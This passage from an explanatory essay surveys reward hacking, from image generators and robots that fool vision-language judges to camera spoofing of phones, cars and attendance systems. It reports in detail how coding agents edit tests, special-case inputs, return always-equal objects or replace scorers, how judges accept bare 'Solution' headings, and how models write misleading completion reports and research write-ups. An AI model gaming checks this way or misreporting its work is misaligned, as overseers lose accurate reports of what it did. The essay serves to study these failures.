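The same method worked well for other prompts. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but training made its pictures much more faithful to such prompts. They also became more like cartoons, possibly because LLaVA recognizes cartoons more easily. A cartoon of a dolphin on a bike is still the picture that the prompt asked for, so this change isn't a case of a depiction replacing the real objective. When the reward was instead for images that compress poorly, the generator eventually produced pure noise, which is reward hacking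 but doesn't involve a depiction.

Black and colleagues presented the turtles as an example and didn't report how often such images appeared. They wrote that there was no general method to prevent this kind of over-optimization, so they manually chose the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate.

### Image rewards in 2026

Researchers have since studied reward hacking in image generators more systematically, but most of the failures they report don't involve a depiction standing in for the target. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. HPS predicts which images people will like, GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, and ORM is a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

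Each reward mostly improved the scores closely related to it and made some others worse. HPS led to garish colors, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes with less variety. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated and unrealistic. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

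A test on 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly flawed image and one clean one, helps explain why combining the rewards only partly worked. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The sum of the two rewards is therefore still a poor measure of these flaws.

Hong and colleagues responded with ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added it to HPS and GDino, the generator's realism score on one benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and its consistency with the prompts rose from 0.32 to 0.33, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.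 These benchmark scores came from another model, GPT-4o, rather than from human raters.

These failures are general reward hacking. A duplicated limb or a garish sky doesn't represent anything requested in the prompt, so it fails the first condition of the membership test. ArtifactReward might well penalize "sixx ttutttas" for its mangled letters. But one version of its refined question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles, and a neatly lettered "six turtles" could easily pass as a style.

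*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single opaque score with a list of explicit rules. The paper's main example of reward hacking uses a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained for 500 steps on HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences, added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still got a high score. This is general reward hacking too, because the person doesn't stand for the hat or its position.

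Their method starts with 256 pairs of images that people have already compared. A vision-language model proposes rules that could explain the choices, and a statistical procedure keeps the 20 most useful ones and gives each a weight. The reward for an image is then

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀

where pⱼ is the probability the judge gives to "yes" when asked whether the image satisfies rule j, and wⱼ is that rule's weight.

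On a benchmark of short prompts, this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 65.3% to 71.6%, compared with 68.8% for HPSv3. In a separate test, 30 annotators chose among images from four versions of the generator and picked those from the version trained on rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that the rules help, although the test covered only 20 prompts.

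Rules make it easier to see why an image scored well, but a vision-language model still judges from the image whether each rule is met. A rule requiring the requested number of objects would help with the turtles only if the judge counted them and ignored the lettering.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, which is closer to the turtle case. To counter this, the paper adds a reward that checks each image for such text. The text would count as a depiction if it named an object missing from the image, but not if it were meaningless and just happened to raise the score.

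### Robots that look successful to a vision-language model

In *SOLE-R1*, the closest recent parallel to the 2017 hand, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real tabletop. The robots started with random actions and had no demonstrations. Their only reward was a model's running estimate, from video, of how close they were to finishing each task.

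Schroeder and colleagues compared each reward model's progress reports with the robot's actual progress. With GPT-5 or one of Google's Gemini models as the judge, many robots ended up with high reported progress and almost no real success. Robots succeeded at least half the time on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini, compared with 24 with SOLE-R1, a smaller model the researchers had trained for this job.

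They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause:

| Main error by the reward model | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | SOLE-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported success that the video contradicted | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| Relied on appearances that usually go with success | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| Couldn't tell the state of a partly hidden object | 11% | 13% | 29% |
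| Other | 15% | 12% | 13% |

Errors in the first row included counting a blocked view of an object as a lift and a gripper near an object as a grasp. The robots learned to arrange objects or the camera in ways that produced these errors. SOLE-R1 more often erred by giving too little reward for real progress.

Some of these cases are surely depictions, such as a gripper posed as if it were holding something. But the 42% isn't a rate of depictions, because a model can also report success when the scene doesn't look successful to anyone else, as when a cube is hidden behind the gripper. The percentages are also based on a fairly small number of failures, and stronger models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro.

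Another experiment by Schroeder and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They retrained SOLE-R1 without its videos of failed attempts and left the robots' learning method unchanged. The robots then exploited the reward much more often, by hovering near objects, lining things up without finishing the task, or hiding the failure from view.

A judge can make this kind of mistake even when no robot has learned to exploit it. Lee and colleagues describe a real robot that had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. In the last frame, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. A robot trained on that score would have no incentive to put the monkey down. On another task, the same model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

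Researchers have also found misleading successes in generated video. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose video rewards to train models that predict what a robot's actions will look like. In some high-scoring videos, blur or shadow hid physical defects, and others showed little movement. Some seemed to follow the instruction but broke the laws of physics.

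The physically impossible videos are the best candidates for depictions, since they show a task being completed in a way no robot could manage. Blur only removes evidence of a problem. It isn't clear how much of this the models learned from the rewards, because the scores mostly stayed within a narrow range during training.

Li and colleagues changed the evaluator so that it first records what a video shows without being given the instruction, which makes it less likely to report something just because the instruction asks for it. It then checks that record against a fixed list of the task's requirements. A video gets no reward if the essential part of the task isn't visible, however good the rest looks.

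### How training finds a weakness nobody planted

An attacker who tapes "iPod" to an apple has to know or guess that the classifier responds to written words. The image generator could learn a similar trick with no prior information about LLaVA, because letter-like marks only had to appear in some of its pictures by chance and earn a slightly higher reward than usual. If one picture in 1,000 had such marks, there would be about 50 among the 50,000 images that Black and colleagues' setup could generate in roughly four hours. Training on each one would make similar marks a little more likely in later pictures.

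In their study of robots that opened the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues give a formula for this process. They consider a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. The best such policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Consider a robot that begins with 10% real grasps, 20% hovers that look like grasps, and 70% misses. The evaluator gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so it correctly rates the real grasp highest. With β = 1/3, the proportions after training are:

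- real grasps: 32%
- hovers: 48%
- misses: 20%

Grasps and hovers both replaced misses. Hovering became more common because it scored above the average attempt (0.32), though never above a real grasp. The success rate tripled, so someone who looked only at that number would miss the problem, as they would in the drawer experiment.

With a much weaker penalty, β = 1/30, real grasps rise to 91% and hovers fall to 9%. Heavy optimization can therefore remove a fake if the evaluator consistently scores it even slightly lower. But if the evaluator can't tell hovers from grasps, as with the 2017 camera view, this example will have two hovers for every grasp at any penalty strength. If the fake scores higher, heavy optimization eliminates the real grasps.

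The formula is only an approximation, because real training also creates new behavior, but it has made some good predictions. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. Luo and colleagues scored the untrained robot's attempts in three arrangements and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of them. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

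They then changed the reward by redrawing each video so that every object the instruction didn't name appeared in its original place. Wrong stacks no longer looked like progress, and training on the new reward eliminated them in the arrangement where they had reached 69%. The formula depends only on how an attempt scores, so it should also apply to depictions, even though the decoy cube isn't a depiction of the red one.

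Learned exploitation can also spread further than a planted label, which affects only the scenes where someone has put it. Black and colleagues found that the effects of their training carried over to animals and activities that weren't in the training prompts. They showed this for improvements in the pictures, but writing the answer in the picture could plausibly carry over too.

Training is more limited than an attacker in that it can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. A robot that moves at random will occasionally pass its hand between the camera and an object, and an image generator will sometimes produce shapes that look like letters. But the simulated household robot that picked up a sticker would never have printed one by accident.

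## Language-model agents that produce the signs of finished work

Language models write headings, conclusions and progress reports in almost every answer. If an evaluator accepts these in place of the work, training has many chances to reinforce them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. An evaluator reduces work with many features to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

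### Judges that accept the opening of an answer

Many training setups use a language model as the judge. The judge receives a question, a reference answer known to be correct, and the response of the model being trained, and it outputs yes or no. A yes gives a reward of 1 and a no gives 0. This seems like a safe use of a language model, since comparing two answers is usually easier than finding one.

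In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently rewarded these responses.

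Like the note on the apple, the word "Solution" names something that is missing. Zhao and colleagues later found that this judge accepted the bare heading for 90.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems. If the model in training can solve 20% of such problems, honest attempts earn an average reward of about 0.2, while the bare heading earns about 0.91. Honest attempts would earn more on problems that the model solves 95% of the time, so the heading's advantage is greatest on the hardest problems.

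Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses to a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Six of the responses were opening phrases or words for "solution" in several languages. The other four were a blank space and three punctuation marks, which don't depict anything. These four make a useful control, though Zhao and colleagues group all ten together as "master keys". Averaging their results over the five question sets gives these rates of wrong acceptance:

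| Judge | Blank space or punctuation | Three English opening phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o1 | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 80% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 86% | 78% |

With o1 and GPT-4o, the phrases succeeded about three times as often as the punctuation, so the meaning of the words probably matters. LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space more readily than a promise to solve the problem. A blank space doesn't look like an answer, so the model can't have accepted it for resembling one. So only part of this result shows a depiction passing for the thing depicted. The phrases are also longer than the punctuation marks, so an unrelated phrase of the same length would have been a better control.

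Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can do well on typical inputs and still be wrong about the input that scores highest, which was also an issue in the smiley-face dispute.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school arithmetic. Hiding the question from the judge reduced the arithmetic rate to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking that the reference answer fitted the question, which it always did, and its verdicts depended little on the response. On a second set of general questions, hiding the question reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

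Zhao and colleagues also trained two new judges on an extra 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled wrong. Both judges accepted fewer than 1% of the empty responses on average.

### Tests that pass without the function

Programmers check code with tests, which are short programs that call a function and compare its output with the expected output. Tests cover only a few of the function's possible inputs. Code that returns the right values for those inputs and is useless for others is an imitation of the function, but it passes the same tests as the real one.

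A pass on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show whether the agent wrote a working solution or code that only satisfies the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. For example, the task might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while an altered test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails this test, but an agent can pass it by adding a line that treats 7 as a special case. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent takes a shortcut.

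The altered tests come in two versions. The one-off version changes a single expected value, as in the example with the number 7. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects a different result from the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts per task. They were told to follow the written description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests.

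GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems. These rates show how often the agents produced the sign of success on tasks where honest work could not succeed, so they are not rates for everyday programming.

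The agents used four kinds of shortcut:

- editing the tests
- treating the tested inputs as special cases
- making the function count its calls, so that it could return different answers to the same question
- returning an object that reports itself equal to anything

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of these in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests more than 79% of the time.

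When an agent edits a test, there are two evaluators, the test program and the developer. The case fails the membership test for the test program, because the agent has replaced the program's result with another, much as it would by overwriting the score. But the case meets the membership test for the developer, who sees only a message that all the tests passed and accepts it as a report that the code works.

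A language model can serve as the second evaluator by reading the record of the agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is spread over several files.

Later models still take these shortcuts. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model took shortcuts at a rate of 37.5% on a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged them. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

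In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They gave the model hints about two shortcuts: returning the expected answers for the tested inputs, and ending the program with a success signal before any test ran. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each. In the runs where the model took up the shortcuts, it was using them almost every time by the end. Because of the hints, the results show how quickly a model adopts a false sign of success that it already knows about, not how it finds one.

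Jose and Stastny were replicating a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which trained models on coding tasks with similar weaknesses. Those models then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Misalignment also rose in the replication as the model learned the shortcuts, but not in runs where the model never learned them.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes shortcuts that nobody had set up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found them in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad collection of software tasks and about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, including every attempt at one of the research tasks. METR suggests that the shortcuts may have been more common on the research tasks because the agent could read the whole scoring program for them.

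METR's examples differ in how far they involve a depiction. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. The answer was correct, but it suggested a calculation that the program had never done. In another task, o3 returned an object that had the right shape and data type and counted as equal to anything. The object partly imitated a real answer and partly interfered with the comparison. In a third, o3 replaced the scorer with one that always reported success. This overwrote the scoring system instead of presenting it with a depiction, though the printed accuracy of 1.0 would have been a false report to anyone who read it.

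A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

### Reports of completion

The easiest sign of finished work for an agent to produce is a statement that the job is done, because the agent doesn't have to get past a test. The user accounts in *Babysitting AI Agents* show that people accept such statements, but finding out how often they are false requires an independent record of what the agent did.

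AI developers now test for false claims of finished work before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows an operator's instruction to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. A company that uses the model can therefore influence how far customers can rely on the model's reports.

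Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the system card for an earlier pair of models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 65% rate suggests that the test used situations likely to prompt such summaries, so neither number should be read as a rate for ordinary work. If the comparison is right, the improvement is still very large.

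An agent can also falsely report how it did the work. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the online summary about Claude Mythos Preview, lists cases in which the model fabricated input data or cited sources it had not consulted. A citation implies that the model read the source, and a reader who checks only that the source exists will accept the citation.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The cheating rate was close to zero on almost all of them. An automated grader flagged a few attempts, but these seemed at first to be grader errors, judging by the model's descriptions of its solutions. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and the descriptions were false. The model had stated slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution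 did.

### Write-ups of research

Research is harder to check than a bug fix because the product is a document and the reader sees little else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

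Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjustment for the extra time it took. This gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, but Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. Suppose a technique does nothing, and luck makes the measured score vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will still show an improvement of about 1.5 points on average.

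An honest account of the ten runs would let a reader correct for this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail techniques that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those techniques were based on. This wasn't directly untrue, as Owen and Bye note, but the write-ups looked like reports of a discovery and left out the evidence that there wasn't one.

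Newer models whose training data probably included the published method did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method. Its account did not mention the method, but the model had searched the starting code for the method's name.

Strictly, these write-ups fail the second condition for membership, because Epoch's reviewers checked the work and did not accept the claims. They show that an agent will produce the depiction, and that someone who read only the document could have accepted it. To prevent that, people who knew the subject had to review each result, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research.

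Automated checking may be catching up. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, point out that AI can now write complete public policy studies that "look like real papers". They built a benchmark of errors in such research and measured how many of the errors language models could find. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%, in the part of the benchmark with a single error per paper.

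This weighs against the 2025 results on judges, which are old by the field's standards. A model that can find 99% of errors in a paper is unlikely to accept the word "Solution" as a proof. But the comparison has two limits. The 99% is the share of errors found and doesn't account for false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with a different model. Also, no one who wrote these papers had been trained to get past this checker, whereas the collapsed model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had been rewarded for getting past its judge. A model that is good at finding errors can also still write misleading accounts of its own work. The best checker appears to be the same model that left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch.

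### Mistakes, overconfidence and strategy

Some false reports are surely mistakes. An agent that has changed 14 of 15 files may have lost track of the last one. An agent may also be overconfident and report success when it should report a good chance of success. METR describes a case of genuine confusion on one programming task, where o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were stored in its environment. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought training had probably instilled the habit, but it admitted that the label was debatable. Owen and Bye are also unsure whether the inflated results reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

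When an agent misleads a user by reporting changes to a file it left unchanged, the depiction has satisfied the evaluator, whether the agent made a mistake or reported success because such reports get rewarded. The remedy depends on the cause. Better tools for keeping track of files would reduce mistakes but would do nothing about reports driven by reward.

An honest coding error won't satisfy two contradictory tests, but an agent might still take a shortcut because it misread the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tested for that by varying the wording on the short conflicting problems. Under the two loosest instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both took shortcuts more than 85% of the time. One of these asked for code that passed all the tests, so an agent might reasonably have given the tests priority, but the rate was also above 85% under the other, which left that request out. Under the strictest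 instructions, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Much of GPT-5's behavior on these problems therefore depended on its instructions, and much less of o3's did.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving agents a way to stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's shortcut rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that asks for help when it can has evidently recognized that something is wrong with the task. So the OpenAI models, at least, took many of their shortcuts despite noticing the contradiction.

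Asking the agent afterwards takes less work but is less reliable. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. The question itself might have hinted that something was wrong, but o3 reliably answered yes on some other tasks where it had cheated, so the question doesn't always produce a no. In those cases, o3 may have misunderstood what the user wanted. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one research task, it still planned to cheat in a majority of runs. The instruction made little difference here, whereas better instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's shortcuts on the short problems.

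Better evidence comes from what a model wrote while it was working, before anyone asked. In its record for Epoch, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the records show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. An innocent statistical mistake is therefore hard to believe, although the records don't establish why the models said so little about the reruns in their write-ups. This evidence also depends on the models having written candidly. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

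Another approach is to change something that should have no effect on honest errors. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line didn't help with the task, so if the shortcuts were mistakes, their rate should have stayed about the same. The line may just have made the model more careful, though. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This doesn't reveal the model's motive, because a confused model and one that cheats whether or not it is being tested would both produce that result.

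Evaluators could also count both the unfinished tasks an agent reports as done and the finished tasks it reports as not done. Suppose an agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks and misjudges a tenth of its work at random. It will report about three unfinished tasks as done and about seven finished tasks as not done. If it instead reports 20 unfinished tasks as done and makes no errors of the other kind, carelessness does not explain the errors. The agent could still be overconfident, or it could have learned a habit of claiming success because training rewarded the claim. To distinguish between these two explanations, evaluators could give the agent no reward for saying that a task is done and see whether the false reports continue.

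## Field reports of cameras and official records satisfied by pictures

Cameras are now used to issue penalties, unlock phones and record attendance at work, and pictures of people have passed for the people themselves in all three uses. In November 2018, a facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo identified Dong Mingzhu, the chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, as a pedestrian crossing on a red light. Local police said the camera had captured her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus (Tang, 2018).

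Many Chinese cities were using cameras like this one to shame jaywalkers in public. In *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, Li describes Dong's face on a huge screen beside the street. According to Engadget (2018), the system also posted her government ID and her name, with the wrong surname. The police later deleted the violation and said they had upgraded the system.

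The system correctly identified Dong's face but mistook her picture on the bus for a person at the crossing. A more accurate face matcher would have done the same. The case meets all three conditions of the membership test, and the police publicly withdrew the verdict. It involved no deception, because the bus was carrying an ordinary advertisement and nobody gained from the error. The police didn't explain the upgrade, which may have helped the system tell pictures from people or may only have made the matching stricter.

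### Cars that brake for pictures or drive into them

A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while a person remains responsible for the car, and it uses sensors to detect whether the road ahead is clear. In experiments published in 2020, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. A Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 miles per hour slowed to 14. Another Model X stopped in the middle of a campus road because a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a screen. Mobileye 630, another commercial system, gave false notifications in response to similar images.

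The researchers blamed the training data, which contained real pedestrians and signs but no pictures of them labeled as pictures. In the smiley-face dispute, Yudkowsky described the same gap in training data.

The Model X braked for the projected pedestrian even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could in principle have shown that nothing solid was there. But a second sensor helps only if its readings can override the camera's, and designers have good reason to be cautious about allowing that, because braking for a picture is usually much less harmful than failing to brake for a person.

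A picture can also hide an obstacle. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* describes a March 2025 test in which Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, disguised a Styrofoam wall as the road behind it. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance function, drove through the wall at 40 miles per hour. A Lexus prototype with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, stopped before reaching it. Rober concluded that the Tesla failed because it had no lidar.

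Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports several objections to this test. Rober used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced software. The video combined several takes, and the Lexus came from Luminar, which develops lidar systems.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. An older Model Y failed to detect the wall on every attempt, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, computer and software stopped by itself every time. Paul says in PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) that he had "no doubt" the Model Y would have gone through the wall.

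The second test weakens Rober's explanation. The Cybertruck relies on cameras and has no lidar, so a camera-based system can detect at least one such wall. But Paul's two cars had different cameras, computers and software, so we can't tell from his test which of these made the difference. Both videos also used walls built to fool a car. Dnistran considers the situation extremely unlikely on a real road. That seems right for painted walls but less so for pictures of people and signs, which are common on buses and billboards.

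### Phones and age checks

Security specialists call it a presentation attack when someone shows a recognition system a photo, screen or mask in place of a live person. Consumer organizations have tested phones for this more systematically than anyone has tested cars. Sophos News' *A photo will unlock many Android phones using facial recognition* (2019) reports that a photograph of the owner unlocked 42 of 110 phones, or 38%, in a test by the Dutch group Consumentenbond. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reports a similar share from Britain, 19 of 48 phones.

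Adam Speight, who covers smartphones for Which?, reports that a printed photo unlocked 133 (64%) of the 208 phones the organization had tested since October 2022. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Which? chose the models it tested, so some of the change from year to year could come from a different mix of cheap and expensive phones.

Most Android phones take an ordinary flat picture of the user's face, which doesn't directly measure depth. Apple's system projects thousands of dots onto the face to measure its shape, and is much harder to fool. Google's recent Pixel phones use a flat picture but also resist the photo. As with the Cybertruck, a system that relies on an ordinary camera can apparently learn to reject at least some pictures.

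Not all the manufacturers consider this a defect. Motorola told Which? that it designed face unlock mainly for convenience and recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before turning on the feature. Most British banking apps and Google Wallet don't accept the weaker kind of face recognition, which gives the manufacturers' position some support. But a photo can still give a thief access to messages, email and pictures, and Which? found that Motorola and OnePlus had released 27 vulnerable models without what it considers an adequate warning.

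Age checks became another target in July 2025, when British law began requiring many online services to keep children away from harmful content. Some services estimate a user's age from their face. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025) describes a user of the chat platform Discord who reported passing as an adult with a picture of a video-game character modeled on the actor Norman Reedus. The picture reportedly also passed a second check meant to confirm that a real person was present.

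The age estimate may have been fairly accurate, because the character looks like a middle-aged man. As in Ningbo, the system could have assessed the face correctly while mistaking who was in front of the camera. The evidence for this case is a user's account and a screenshot, but other sources describe similar cases. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, includes reports from the age-check industry of people using game avatars and fake driving licenses.

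Euronews (2026) reports on a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which children described using video-game characters and videos of other people's faces for age checks. One mother had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and the check had judged him to be 15. The moustache is an unusually small depiction, made of a few lines that stand for facial hair.

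*Response to Internet Matters report*, by the industry's trade association, AVPA, calls such stories "striking as anecdotes" and attributes any successes to poor implementation, since a properly configured check should reject a drawn moustache or a cartoon character. The association has an interest in defending the technology, but Ofcom's findings partly support it. Of 29 services that estimated age from faces, 25 explicitly said they used liveness detection, which tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Two others used video selfies, and the remaining two were considering adding liveness detection.

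A company that buys an age check can weaken or disable its safeguards. The law firm Slaughter and May says Ofcom fined a provider called AVS £1 million. AVS's age check relied on an uploaded photo of an adult, which Ofcom considered too easy for children to get around.

### Wages that depend on photographs

A phone or a car responds in a moment, but an attendance photograph may pass through several offices before it leads to a payment. India ran such a system for the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which guaranteed paid work to rural households. A new law replaced the act behind the scheme on July 1, 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Historic Operationalisation of the VB–G RAM G Act* (2026).

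The government introduced an attendance app in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022. According to India Education Diary's *Change in Geo Tagged Rules*, a supervisor photographed the workers in the morning and again at least four hours later, and the phone had to be within 10 meters of the site's recorded location. Supervisors without a signal could take the photos offline and upload them later that day. In an answer to parliament, the Ministry of Rural Development presented the time-stamped, location-tagged photos as a way to ensure transparency. By August 2025, supervisors were marking about 95% of attendance through the app.

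On July 8, 2025, the same ministry sent the states a letter about misuse of the system. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the seven problems it identified:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- photographs of existing pictures, in place of live ones
- a recorded number of workers that differed from the number present
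- gender records that didn't match
- the same photograph on several muster rolls, which are the lists used to calculate wages
- morning and afternoon photographs that didn't match
- no afternoon photograph at all

The Wire calls the second of these "photographs of photographs". The steps from the workers to their wages then look like this:

workers on an earlier day → old photograph → new photograph of the old one → attendance record → wages

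The time and location stamps belong to the new photograph and can be accurate, because a supervisor did stand at the worksite that morning and take a picture. They show when and where the phone was, but not when the people in the picture were there, so stricter location rules would not have helped.

Photographs of old photographs meet the membership test, and so does one group picture attached to several muster rolls. An unrelated photograph fails the first condition because it doesn't represent the workers. Such images were accepted, which suggests that often nobody looked at the content and the system checked only that a file existed. The ministry blamed a lack of monitoring at the state, district and block levels.

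The letter calls for action against deliberate manipulation, but a false picture doesn't always mean that the work wasn't done. Critics had complained for years that the app was unreliable and poorly suited to rural conditions. A supervisor whose phone failed in the morning might have photographed an old picture so that people who were working would get paid. The ministry would then have reason to reject the picture but not to withhold the wages. Down To Earth's account of the letter doesn't distinguish such cases from theft.

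The ministry responded by telling officials to check the photographs by hand, using existing staff. Officials at one level of government were to check every uploaded picture. The ministry also planned to pay workers for half a day if one photograph was missing, and nothing if both were. The manual checks should catch many unrelated or repeated pictures. The pay rule is more worrying because it makes pay depend even more on having a picture. Workers could lose half a day's pay for missing one photograph after working all day, or get full pay for appearing in both without working.

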